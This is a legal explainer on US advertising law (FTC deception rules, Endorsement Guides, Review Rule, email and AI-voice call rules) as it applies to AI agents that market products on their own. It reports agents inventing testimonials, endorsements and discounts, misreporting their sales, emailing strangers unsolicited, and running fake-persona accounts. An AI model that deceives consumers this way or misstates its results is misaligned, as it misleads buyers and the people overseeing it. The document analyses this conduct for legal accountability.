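# Disclosure and liability when AI agents market products on their own

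## What a marketing agent does and which questions the law asks

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. A marketing agent is one that writes and distributes content meant to sell a product. Its deployer is the business or person that sets the goal and gives the agent access to accounts, money or tools. The main US law on what a marketing agent may publish is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection regulator, enforces it. State statutes and federal rules on reviews and email also apply, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have their own advertising laws.

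A message from a marketing agent raises several legal questions. Is it advertising, which must disclose the seller's interest? Does the person who seems to be speaking exist? Must readers be told that a machine wrote it? If it misleads people, who is liable, and for how much? The answers depend largely on what people chose and what they left to the software, so this section first explains how the agents work.

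### From a goal to a sale

An agent runs in a loop. A controlling program sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns the next action, such as searching for something, opening a page or typing into a form. The program carries out that action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Over days the record becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the agent also keeps condensed notes, which go into every later call along with any errors they contain.

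A selling contest in the summer of 2025 went through the whole cycle. It took place in the AI Village, where the non-profit Sage gives several AI agents a computer each, internet access and a group chat. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by a Claude model, the organisers told four agents to open a merchandise shop each, and the most profitable shop would win. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

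The agents first compared print-on-demand services, which print and ship a shirt only after someone orders it, and chose designs. Viewers in the group chat then posted invented reports of soaring demand for squirrel and bear merchandise. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a first-person account corrected by human editors, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes dropping its own design, a neural network blooming like a flower, for a Japanese bear.

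The agents needed human help to get accounts. One organiser supplied his details for identity checks, and viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. The organisers later closed the chat to outsiders to see what the agents would do without advice.

The agents had no money for paid advertising, so they marketed by writing. Opus found Telegraph, a publishing site that requires no email verification, and published more than 25 articles there. The shop took 24 orders in the entire contest, but one article announced nine orders in a single hour and a "mystery discount" that might end at any second. Another explained why 47% of orders supposedly arrived in a particular two-hour stretch of the evening.

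That total comes from the organisers' own check of the sales accounts, reproduced in AI Digest's *Holiday*. Opus had made $126 profit on $564 of revenue. Opus had misread its dashboard and overcounted its sales, and o3 had reported none when it had eight. Sonnet had sent its influencer outreach to addresses at a domain that did not exist.

The last step is adjustment. After the o3 agent tested Opus's checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so, Opus kept promoting the shop and presented the finding as part of the mystery.

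People set the goal and the measure of success and decided there would be no advertising budget, but the software chose the products, the outlets and nearly every claim a buyer read. A sales count is a poor check on those claims because a sale counts the same whether the customer believed a true claim or a false one. The count alone therefore gives an agent that repeats whatever sells no reason to drop a false claim.

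### Tools that resemble marketing agents

A scheduling tool publishes human-written text at a time a person picked. A drafting tool writes the text, and a person reads it before it goes out. *Agentic AI In Advertising* (2026), a guide from the New York law firm Davis+Gilbert, compares the drafting tool to a copywriter and the agent to a campaign manager, who decides what to create, when to publish it and how to improve results. The guide lists tasks an agent could do, including running an influencer campaign from first contact to payment, changing prices and creative material as results come in, and moving an advertising budget between outlets.

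Shopping agents book travel or make purchases for consumers, so they read advertising, whereas marketing agents produce it.

Audiences cannot tell whether a post came from a drafting tool or an agent. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a TikTok account full of synthetic women crying over text messages from supportive relatives, with each image ending in a notification from an app that tracks weight-loss injections. A viewer cannot tell from the pictures whether a marketer approved every one or a program posted them unattended. This makes no difference to most of the questions above, since the viewer sees the same images either way, but it matters a good deal when someone has to reconstruct how the post came about.

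### Who chose what

Besides running shops, the AI Village agents promoted products by email. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks in 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, promoting a benefits eligibility screener and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

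One charity, Heifer International, replied and declined the screening tool. An agent recorded the reply as "social proof", other agents picked up the phrase, and within tens of emails they were claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. The agents also invented teacher testimonials and user numbers for the puzzle game. The organisers had asked them to reduce poverty and create a popular game, not to make any of these claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same goals and sent seven accurate emails, so the goals did not inevitably lead to false claims. However, seven is a small sample, and some of the Claude agents were also accurate for their first five or ten emails.

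A later log shows how easily an agent can email a stranger. On Christmas Day 2025 the organisers' goal for the agents was random acts of kindness, and one agent chose to thank the programmer Rob Pike. Willison (2025) reconstructed the steps in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*: the agent extracted Pike's address from a public code archive, typed the message into Gmail, clicked send, and confirmed that the sent-mail count had risen from 58 to 59. These steps took about six minutes of logged activity. After complaints, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison points out that blocking the agents' own mail accounts would not have been enough, since an agent with an open browser can register a new account elsewhere.

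More capable models have not necessarily sold more. When the AI Village repeated an earlier charity fundraiser in 2026, the agents built several websites and a promotional video and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes most of the drop to lost interest among human viewers, who had been the main donors. On one small blogging platform for agents, a single Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Posting at that volume costs a deployer very little and can bring in almost nothing, which leaves many messages to judge and few buyers.

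Andon Labs has AI agents run real shops and cafés. It gave one agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit at a shop named Andon Market, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, stock, pricing, customer engagement and suppliers among Luna's tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, so a customer may be reading the output of a sub-agent that lacked information held elsewhere in the system.

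*On Running a Real Business*, a post under the agent's own name, Luna, says that the agent controls the website, the social media accounts and the bank account, and that most daily decisions happen without human input. Luna refers broken tools and strategic doubts to a human "Board". An AI-written post is weak evidence of how independent the AI is, but the list of tools fits what the reporters found. The post also says that Luna could not open accounts on outside discussion sites, even with permission. Limits like this directly affect whether an agent can fill a forum with invented customers.

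Other developers have left it off. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) describes political campaigns in 2026 in which hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on their own, mostly with the models' safeguards switched off.

The largest commercial episode so far involved iLands, a platform where users create agents that sell services and goods. In September 2026 its agents began emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with offers of paid work. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) counted more than a dozen pitches in three days, at around $25 a job, and quotes one whose sender identified itself as an AI agent. Other agents were selling products. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes one that asked Codega to advertise its five-page game adventure.

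Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to one recipient and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the messages. Even if nobody ordered the emails, people designed the conditions in which the agents sent them. In a post that Smith (2026) reproduced, Tang explained that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, worth roughly $3 to $10 of computing, use about 230 a day on average and stop running when the balance reaches zero. At that rate, an agent has between two and six weeks to find income. The company had also given the agents the means to send email, and it added an unsubscribe link only after the complaints. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026) reports 77,508 active agents by late October, of which 5,210 had acted on the social network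 X.

At Doublespeed, by contrast, people chose the concealment. The startup, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, runs AI-generated TikTok accounts from racks of real smartphones. *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, a 404 Media report, quotes the company's website as saying that it imitates natural phone use so that its content will "appear human" to the platforms' algorithms. AI produces the accounts and posts, and a person does the last 5 percent as "touch up".

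A hacker who got into Doublespeed's system in late 2025 gained control of more than 1,000 phones, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. He also handed over a list of more than 400 accounts. IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* relays 404 Media's finding that about 200 of them were promoting goods, typically without the required advertising disclosures. One account, named Chloe Davis, had posted nearly 200 slideshows of an AI-generated middle-aged woman. It is unclear how much of the posting ran without approval, and Doublespeed did not answer 404 Media's questions. The system may be closer to a tool for running sockpuppets (accounts that pose as independent people while a hidden party controls them) than to an agent with a sales goal.

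### The deception test

The FTC's test for deception under Section 5 has three parts. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, a paper on lending algorithms, set them out this way:

- The act or practice misleads a consumer or is likely to.
- The consumer's interpretation is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The representation is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does, such as whether to buy.

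A seller can fail the first part by stating something false or by leaving something out, such as the fact that its own software wrote a glowing forum post. The FTC does not have to find a customer who was fooled, only show that customers were likely to be.

Opus's mystery discount is a good case for applying the test. According to the articles, customers were getting 38.5% off, but o3 found no such reduction in its purchase test, so the statement was likely to mislead. It was also material, because price affects what people buy. It is less clear whether a reasonable consumer would have believed it. Opus had spent days in the group chat playing a cartoon "dark overlord" at a viewer's suggestion, and someone who had followed that might have taken the discount as another joke, but a stranger who reached the article from a search page would have had no reason to do so.

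None of the three parts depends on what the speaker knew or meant. This matters more for software than for people. Tekofsky's team searched the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model generates before it acts, for a stated intention to lie and found none. Beside the invented user numbers, they found only a note about showing growth in order to "demonstrate relevance". A law based on intent would require deciding whether that note showed an intent to deceive. Section 5 does not require an answer, so Davis+Gilbert expect regulators to treat an AI system's decisions as the company's own. Knowledge does matter later, when the FTC seeks certain civil penalties.

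Section 5 also bans unfair practices, under a separate test. As Gillis and colleagues explain, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. For most of what a marketing agent publishes, deception is the easier case to make, because the regulator can point to the text and does not have to weigh harm against benefits. Every state has a comparable statute, and nearly all of them let consumers sue.

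### The sleep-gummy campaign, an invented example

In a hypothetical campaign, a seller of sleep gummies gives a marketing agent $500 and a goal of 1,000 sales in a month. Nobody tells the agent to deceive anyone. It publishes a "sleep research" website that recommends the product. It also posts 600 forum comments from 40 invented personas, writes 25 five-star reviews, sends 2,000 emails and hires five human influencers.

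The budget is 50 cents per sale, which buys very little conventional advertising. Like the AI Village agents, this one mostly uses free channels that require only text. Each part of the campaign has some precedent and raises a different legal question.

| What the agent does | Nearest documented conduct | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a "sleep research" website | AI Village agents built promotional websites and articles | Is it advertising, and must it name the seller? |
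| Posts 600 comments as 40 people | Doublespeed ran hundreds of synthetic personas | May a seller invent independent customers, and must the reader learn that a machine is speaking? |
| Writes 25 five-star reviews | AI Village agents wrote fictional testimonials | Which rules ban a review by someone who does not exist? |
| Sends 2,000 emails | iLands agents emailed strangers to find buyers | What must a commercial email contain? |
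| Hires five influencers | An AI Village agent tried to recruit influencers by email | Who makes sure that real people disclose their pay? |

Even if the gummies work well, a reader who sees fifteen comments from each of 40 supposed users who say they are sleeping soundly is misled about who is recommending them. The seller, who supplied a budget and a number, may not have read any of the comments.

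## When an agent's post counts as advertising and must disclose the seller's interest

People discount praise for a product when they know it comes from the seller. The FTC therefore treats hiding the seller as deception under Section 5, even if every statement about the product is true. The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply this principle to messages that seem to come from someone other than the seller, such as the comments by the 40 gummy personas. A 2015 FTC policy statement applies it to advertising that looks like something else, such as the gummy seller's "sleep research" website. Email and phone calls are subject to additional rules.

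### The legal status of the Endorsement Guides

The FTC's current *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) set out how the agency applies Section 5 to endorsements and illustrate each principle with invented examples. The Guides create no offence and carry no penalty. To win a case, the FTC has to prove that a message was deceptive under Section 5, and showing that it departed from the Guides is not enough.

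Even so, a deployer has good reason to follow them, because they show which conduct the FTC is likely to pursue. In answers to marketers' questions, FTC staff explain that a Section 5 case can end in an order to refund consumers and follow set requirements in future. Fines need a further basis, such as an earlier formal notice to the company about illegal endorsement practices, or a breach of a binding regulation such as the Review Rule, which bans fake reviews.

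### Endorsements and endorsers

A message is an endorsement if it promotes a product and consumers are likely to take it as the view, finding or experience of someone other than the advertiser, even if the advertiser holds the same view.

An endorsement does not need words of praise. In the FTC's examples, a famous golfer endorses a brand of golf balls by silently hitting them in a commercial, and a student paid by a developer to live-stream a game endorses it by appearing to enjoy it. A brand tag can also be enough. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed celebrity posts for the clothing brand Skims. According to BBB National Programs' *2025 Digital Advertising Digest* (2025), one celebrity's captions never mentioned Skims, but NAD treated the posts as endorsements because the images carried the brand's tag.

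An ordinary customer who buys dog food and praises it online is not endorsing it in the FTC's sense, because the message does not come from the seller. If the manufacturer features that review on its home page, the review becomes an endorsement. The FTC's notice announcing its revised guides, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), applies the same reasoning to an advertiser that retweets a stranger's praise. A marketing agent that finds and reposts praise is therefore producing endorsements, and the seller is liable for any false claims in them.

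A company that speaks as itself is not endorsing anything either. In one FTC example, an announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson is not making an endorsement. In another, an infomercial actor who calls a fitness machine the best he has ever tried is endorsing it, but one who only describes its design, use and price is not. By the same reasoning, an agent can post the gummies' ingredients and price from the brand's own account without endorsing them. If a supposed customer posts the same facts in a forum as a tip, readers will probably take them as that person's recommendation.

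Fictional scenes are harder to classify. The FTC does not count an obvious dramatisation, such as two shoppers discussing detergent in a commercial, as an endorsement. Harrison Dupré described synthetic images of crying women that also promoted AI companions and wellness services. These could count as dramatisations if viewers saw them as staged. Viewers who thought a real woman had posted the pictures would assume she used the app, and the FTC would ask how many viewers were likely to think that.

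Under the Guides, an endorser is the party whose views a message seems to reflect. The 2023 revision added that this party "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". One commenter had called the new wording ambiguous and suggested that if the FTC meant only virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with social media followings), it should say so. The FTC replied that it also meant people who write fake reviews and organisations that do not exist. On that reading, the 40 gummy personas and an invented sleep institute are all endorsers.

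### Whether software can endorse a product

Before the revision, lawyers were unsure how the rules applied to a speaker with no opinions. In a 2019 article, *Does the FTC's Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?*, the law firm Crowell & Moring asked whether the relevant experience was the AI influencer's or its creators', and how the influencer's statements could reflect an honest belief. In a law journal article, Masteralexis, McKelvey and Statz (2021) considered both applying the Guides to robots with special rules and excluding robots from them.

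The current definition of an endorsement depends on what consumers are likely to believe, so software without opinions can fairly clearly produce one whenever readers think that somebody holds the opinion expressed. Otherwise a seller could escape the Guides by replacing a paid reviewer with an invented one. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025), a legal practice guide, also interprets the revised Guides as applying the same standards of truthfulness and disclosure to avatars and AI personas as to people.

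The main objection is that an avatar "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits", as a NAD vice president said in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). The official made the comment in August 2026, after a New York Times investigation found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements.

This is true, but the Guides still apply to the avatar's posts, and many of those posts are deceptive endorsements as a result. The Guides require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and an endorser presented as using the product must actually use it. "I finally slept through the night" fails both requirements when the avatar posts it, even if the gummies work and the post names the seller.

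Lawyers differ slightly on whether a label can help. Protzmann, a NAD attorney, writes in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026) that an "AI-generated" label is not enough when an ad deceives people by suggesting that a real person recommends the product. Nolan advises creators to avoid implying personal experience unless a disclosure can directly accompany the message and be consistent with it, in a law-firm article on the 2023 revision, *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*.

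The Guides leave some room for this. An advertisement may show actors in place of customers if it clearly discloses that they are not actual customers. An avatar could presumably read out a real customer's testimonial on the same terms, provided that its appearance did not exaggerate the results. However, the notice has to make clear whether the words came from a real customer, and the label "AI-generated" discloses only how the picture was made.

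The definition of an endorsement includes findings, which an agent can honestly report. For example, software can compare the prices and ingredients of ten brands of sleep gummies and report what it finds, even though it has never used them. If it acts for one of the ten sellers, readers need to know. Once they do, they will probably read the comparison as that seller's advertising rather than an endorsement, but it still has to be accurate.

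Nolan suggests that characters a brand invents and openly owns may count as spokespersons. Barbie can talk about Barbie products without disclosing a connection because the audience already knows about it. But audiences don't already know about the connection between a gummy seller and a persona it recently invented.

### Material connections

A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. Payment, free products, employment, family relationships, and the chance to win a prize or appear on television can all count. The endorsement must disclose the tie if the audience would not reasonably expect it. This applies even if only a significant minority of the audience does not know about or expect the tie, so a seller cannot rely on most people knowing that influencers get paid.

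People's expectations depend on the setting. A film star in a food commercial need not mention her fee, since viewers assume she is paid. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show or in a social media post must disclose a contract with the clinic. Forum users generally expect other members to speak for themselves, so commercial ties are especially likely to need disclosure there.

One of the FTC's examples closely resembles the gummy comments. In it, an employee of a robot manufacturer promotes the company's new product on a discussion board whose members don't know where the poster works. The employee must disclose the job. An account run by the manufacturer's own software is even more closely tied to the company, so its posts should arguably disclose at least as much.

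A disclosure can leave out the amount of money but must identify the kind of tie between the endorser and the seller. According to the FTC staff, "paid" is enough whether the endorser received $100 or $1,000, but not if the endorser is an employee or co-owner. Mentioning a free 99-cent app while omitting a $50 payment is also inadequate. A gummy persona that admitted to receiving a "free sample" would have the same problem, because it would omit the important fact that the seller controls the account.

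Attacks on competitors can also require disclosure. A paid negative comment about a rival is not an endorsement under the Guides, but it can still be deceptive under Section 5. FTC staff tell influencers who have an endorsement deal to disclose it when they criticise a competing brand.

### Clear and conspicuous disclosure

The Guides require disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous", which means difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Disclosures on websites and social media must also be unavoidable. A disclosure must be made at least in the same form as the endorsement, whether spoken or visual, so a video that endorses a product in both ways needs both kinds of disclosure. Nothing else in the message may contradict the disclosure.

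Many disclosures fail because of where they appear:

- **On the profile page only.** People see a post in their feed without visiting the profile.
- **Behind a "more" link.** This fails if readers can see the endorsement without clicking but not the disclosure.
- **In the comments under a post, or behind a button marked "disclosure".** Both are easy to avoid.
- **In the text description of a TikTok video.** The print is small and competes with the video.
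- **On the home page of a review site.** Visitors may go straight to an individual review.

Platforms' own disclosure labels are not always enough. In one of the FTC's examples, a platform tool shows small white text on a light background for five seconds, which is too easy to miss. But the National Advertising Division found certain uses of TikTok Shop's "creator earns commission" label appropriate after Procter & Gamble challenged influencer advertising by Blueland, a competing household products company (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Blueland TikTok Shop Influencer Disclosures Appropriate*, 2025).

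FTC staff consider "Ad" or "#ad" at the start of a post likely to work as a disclosure, and prefer "Sponsored by" with the brand's name to "Sponsored" alone. They reject "thank you", "#ambassador" and a brand name run together with "ad" in one hashtag. Some of their sample phrases, such as "BRAND paid me to tell you about it", would be false coming from a fictional persona, who cannot have been paid. Such an account would need something closer to "The company that makes these gummies runs this account".

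Each post needs its own disclosure, since readers may not have seen the earlier ones. The gummy campaign therefore needs 600 disclosures, one in each comment. A program can easily attach a fixed sentence to everything an agent publishes, but keeping that sentence visible is harder, because sites shorten posts in different ways and a disclosure that appears on a computer may disappear on a phone. An agent that tailors posts to different groups also has to tailor the disclosure. For example, if it writes an advertisement in another language for people who cannot read English, the disclosure must be in that language too.

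A disclosure can also disappear when somebody reposts the endorsement. In the FTC's example, the tennis player posts about the eye clinic and the clinic shares the post on its own account. If the shared version does not clearly show a disclosure, the clinic has to add one. A marketing agent could easily make this mistake by quoting an influencer's praise without the "#ad" at the top, or by linking to the middle of a video whose disclosure is at the beginning.

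Reposting can also make an old endorsement misleading. If a manufacturer has changed its paint since a contractor praised it, the manufacturer must check that the contractor also thinks well of the new version before sharing that praise again. An agent that reposts whichever posts did best cannot account for a change in the paint unless someone tells it.

FTC staff think that a paid promoter who answers a question by email probably does not need to disclose the connection, because the person asking is likely to know about it already. That reasoning does not cover a public reply, which also reaches people who do not know. When the promoter is a persona posing as a gummy customer, even a private reply needs a disclosure, because the person asking believes they are writing to another customer.

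### Advertising that looks like something else

The older rule is that consumers must be able to recognise advertising as advertising. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, issued in December 2015, summarises almost fifty years of cases and advice on this rule. The FTC considers the overall impression a message makes through its layout, style and setting. A false impression of the message's nature or source can be material even if it only leads people to read or click on something they would otherwise have ignored.

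The FTC first addressed advertising disguised as journalism in 1967 and 1968, in response to a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants by describing their food in the style of a feature article. It called for a clear label, "ADVERTISEMENT", close to the column. It also warned that some advertisements imitate articles so exactly that they would deceive readers even with a label. In later cases the FTC challenged a sunglasses infomercial made to look like a consumer investigation and weight-loss websites made to look like news reports. It alleged that one of those websites was deceptive even though the word "Advertorial" appeared in small print at the top.

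The gummy seller's website closely resembles two of the FTC's examples. In a 2015 case, the agency alleged that marketers of children's dietary supplements had passed off their own website as an independent scientific resource. The Guides describe a hypothetical trampoline manufacturer that runs a review site under the name of an independent trampoline institute. The site also covers competitors' trampolines, but it is deceptive because it falsely appears independent.

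A late disclosure does not solve the problem. If an agent posts a headline about new sleep research and the reader learns only after clicking that a gummy company wrote it, the headline has already misled them. The FTC applied the same principle to door-to-door selling in the 1970s, when encyclopedia salespeople got into homes by pretending to conduct surveys. Its order made them show a card stating their purpose before they went in. A persona that discusses insomnia in a forum for a week before it mentions the gummies would be a modern equivalent of the fake survey.

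Obvious advertising needs no label. The FTC's example is a picture of a sports car in a news feed with an invitation to come and drive it. An agent that posts offers from an account with the brand's name therefore usually doesn't need to add a disclosure, unless readers would not connect that name with the product.

### Commercial email and AI-voice calls

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main federal law on commercial email, allows senders to email people without their consent. It bans false sender information and misleading subject lines. The sender must also label the message as an advertisement, unless the recipient agreed to receive it, and must include a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out request. The Act also applies to small mailings and to email sent to businesses.

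An agent can easily breach some of these duties. If it signs an email with the name of an invented sleep researcher, or writes "Re: your question" to somebody who never asked one, it has probably broken the rules on sender information or subject lines. An opt-out request applies to the seller and not just to the address that sent the email, so an agent that opens a new mail account still has to honour it. An agent's notes can be incomplete or garbled, so the seller needs to keep the opt-out list somewhere that every agent and sub-agent must check. To the extent that the iLands agents' emails were commercial, the law required them to include a way to opt out from the first email onward, not just after complaints.

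Phone calls are much more restricted. Telemarketers must promptly disclose that they are calling to sell something. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 also limits calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. Under the FCC's rules, a seller needs the recipient's written consent before making a sales call with such a voice to a mobile or home phone. The call must identify the business at the start and offer an automated way to opt out. An agent with a synthetic voice therefore cannot lawfully cold-call consumers from a list, although it could email the same people.

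In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI as well. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A defendant can now ask a court to reject the 2024 ruling, but it would have to argue that a computer-generated voice is not artificial under that law.

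### What the gummy campaign must disclose

| Part of the campaign | What it must disclose | Where | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep research" website | The gummy seller runs the site | Prominently on each page, and in posts or headlines that link to it | Only if the site stops posing as independent research |
| 600 forum comments | The seller controls the account | In every comment, next to the recommendation | No, if an invented person claims to have used the gummies |
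| 2,000 emails | The message is an advertisement, who sent it, a postal address and how to opt out | Accurate sender and subject lines, with the rest in the message | Yes, if the claims are true |
| Five influencers' posts | The seller paid for the post | In every post, and in the picture or sound if the endorsement is there | Yes, if the influencers tried the gummies and give their honest views |

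The seller could keep the website by putting the brand's name on it and dropping the claim to be a research body. The comments are harder to fix, because an honest disclosure would reveal that one company posted all 600 while posing as 40 independent customers. Comments with that disclosure would probably persuade few readers and might well break the forum's rules.

Disclosure also doesn't prove that the gummies work. The Guides treat a customer's account of a product's effects as a claim by the seller that the product has those effects, and usually that other buyers can expect similar results. The seller needs evidence for both claims, and testimonials do not count as scientific evidence. A line such as "results not typical" is unlikely to help, because the FTC tested that wording and a stronger version, and neither did enough to stop people from taking the results as typical.

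The influencers are the easiest part of the campaign to run lawfully because they can try the product. The agent may write their posts, because FTC staff see nothing inherently wrong with pre-written text as long as it is true of the person who posts it. But if the agent sends all five influencers the sentence "I've taken these every night for a month" before the gummies arrive, the posts will be false even with "#ad" at the top.

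## Fake reviewers, invented customers and bought engagement

Even if a seller discloses that it runs an account, describing an experience nobody had is still deceptive, for example when a fictional persona promoting gummies says it recovered from insomnia. The same is true of posting a review signed by a customer who doesn't exist.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), or Review Rule, took effect on 21 October 2024 and bans several practices of this kind. Section 5 already prohibited all of them, but the Rule makes it easier for the FTC to obtain penalties and refunds. It applies mainly to businesses, meaning anyone who sells products or services, including advertising agencies and brokers of fake reviews. Ordinary consumers are not liable for what they write in a review.

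### When a forum comment is a testimonial

Some parts of the Rule apply only to reviews and others only to testimonials. A consumer review is an evaluation that a real or supposed consumer submits to a website, or a section of one, dedicated to such evaluations. A star rating counts even without text. A consumer testimonial is an advertising or promotional message that people are likely to take as the opinion or experience of a consumer who has used the product. If a seller pays for a review or features it in an advertisement, the review is also a testimonial.

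The FTC told a consumer group that Reddit posts would not count as reviews, because Reddit is not dedicated to reviews, but that they might be testimonials, for example if an advertiser had paid for them. A customer who praises a product without any incentive or tie to the company is not giving a testimonial, even on the company's own forum.

The seller's involvement is therefore the deciding factor. The gummy personas' recommendations are testimonials because they come from the seller's software and look like customers' experiences. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes a similar case, in which the supplement seller TruHeight settled allegations about fake reviews and social media profiles. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the FTC alleged that TruHeight used the fake profiles to praise itself on its own pages.

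Some of the 600 comments may still fall outside the Rule. A comment that only sympathises with another user's insomnia promotes nothing, although it makes the persona's later recommendation more believable. A comment attacking a rival's gummies may not count as a promotional message either. A fake review of those gummies is a clearer violation, because the ban on writing fake reviews is not limited to the seller's own products.

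### Invented people and invented experience (section 465.2)

Under section 465.2(a), a business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of the following:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer has used the product or otherwise had experience with it
- what that experience was

This provision does not require the business to have known that the review was false. A seller who never read what its agent posted can therefore still violate it, if the agent's writing counts as the seller's.

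The Rule itself does not mention AI, but the FTC addressed it in a footnote to the statement of basis and purpose, the explanation it published with the Rule. The FTC noted that AI tools make it quick and cheap to generate large numbers of realistic fake reviews, and said that the Rule covers AI-generated reviews. This reading fits the Rule's wording, since none of the three misrepresentations depends on who or what wrote the text.

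The FTC did not ban AI-generated characters, however. Its original proposal covered any testimonial by someone who does not exist, and trade associations objected that this would also ban harmless material such as satire. The FTC then limited the ban to material misrepresentations, partly so that companies could keep using virtual influencers. FTC staff take the same approach to stock avatars, the ready-made AI presenters that some platforms offer. An avatar's testimonial violates the Rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. A celebrity's avatar may not praise a product without the celebrity's permission if reasonable consumers would think the endorsement was real.

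The Rule covers false experiences but not false opinions. If an influencer tries the gummies, hates them and writes "I love these", the post misstates an opinion, which can be deceptive under Section 5 but does not violate section 465.2. A post saying "I was asleep in twenty minutes" describes an event, so the Rule applies if that never happened.

Even slight experience with a product can support a review if the reviewer does not exaggerate it. A trade association asked the FTC about someone who had only seen a product's label, and the FTC accepted that as legitimate experience. By that standard, a seller's openly identified software can compare the labels of rival gummies, but signing the comparison as a mother of two would falsely claim that such a reviewer exists.

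### AI help for real customers, and AI summaries

The Rule does not stop a real customer from using AI to write a review. The review still has to be true, and a seller that supplies the wording takes on some responsibility for it. A trade association asked the FTC to confirm that a review written by a real consumer cannot count as written by a business. The FTC did not confirm this, and pointed out that a business might employ a real consumer to write fifty reviews under different names.

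The FTC expects a business that provides the text of a testimonial to have a reasonable basis for believing it is true of the person giving it. As an example, the FTC cites a complaint alleging that Google had radio presenters record scripted praise for a smartphone but refused to give them the phone.

The gummy seller could therefore offer a writing assistant that asks customers how long they took the gummies and what happened, then drafts a review for them to approve. But the assistant might invent details. A customer who types "good, slept better" might get back a paragraph about three weeks of unbroken sleep and post it without reading closely. The seller's software would have written the false part, so the seller would arguably have created a false review.

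An AI summary of real reviews is harder to classify. The FTC did not mention such summaries in the Rule or its explanation of the provisions. A summary is not a consumer review, because no consumer submitted it. It could be a testimonial if it promotes the product and shoppers take it as an account of customers' experiences. However, the definition refers to the experience of "a consumer" rather than of customers in general.

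The Rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews from some of its bans, but the exemption probably does not protect a summary of those reviews. It covers the technology that lets people see the reviews consumers submitted. The FTC rejected a broader definition from Amazon, though it confirmed that a host may combine star ratings into an average. Unlike an average, a summary can add new claims. An accurate summary should be safe under the Rule, but one that invents a benefit no reviewer mentioned could violate section 465.2 if it counts as a testimonial. Whether or not it does, it could also be deceptive under Section 5.

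### Paying for reviews (sections 465.2 and 465.4)

A seller that buys fake reviews or spreads fake testimonials violates section 465.2(b) if it knew or should have known that they were fake. It does not have to investigate every review it pays for, but it cannot ignore warning signs. The FTC's examples are reviews that appear too soon after purchase, arrive in large numbers within a short time or describe the wrong product. A seller that hires an agency to generate reviews should therefore be suspicious if 25 appear in one afternoon.

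Section 465.4 applies even when the reviewers are real. It bans offering an incentive for a review on the condition, stated or implied, that the review be positive or negative. According to the FTC, offering a $5 coupon to diners who say how much they "loved" a steakhouse breaks the Rule, because customers could reasonably think that only praise earns the coupon. Offering a discount for a review without suggesting what it should say does not break the Rule.

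An agent that tests different email wordings and keeps whichever brings in the most five-star reviews could easily choose the illegal one, because it will tend to favour the enthusiastic version. Three commenters argued that disclosing the incentive should be enough. The FTC disagreed, partly because many shoppers see only the average rating, not the disclosure, and partly because some customers will write praise they do not mean to get the reward.

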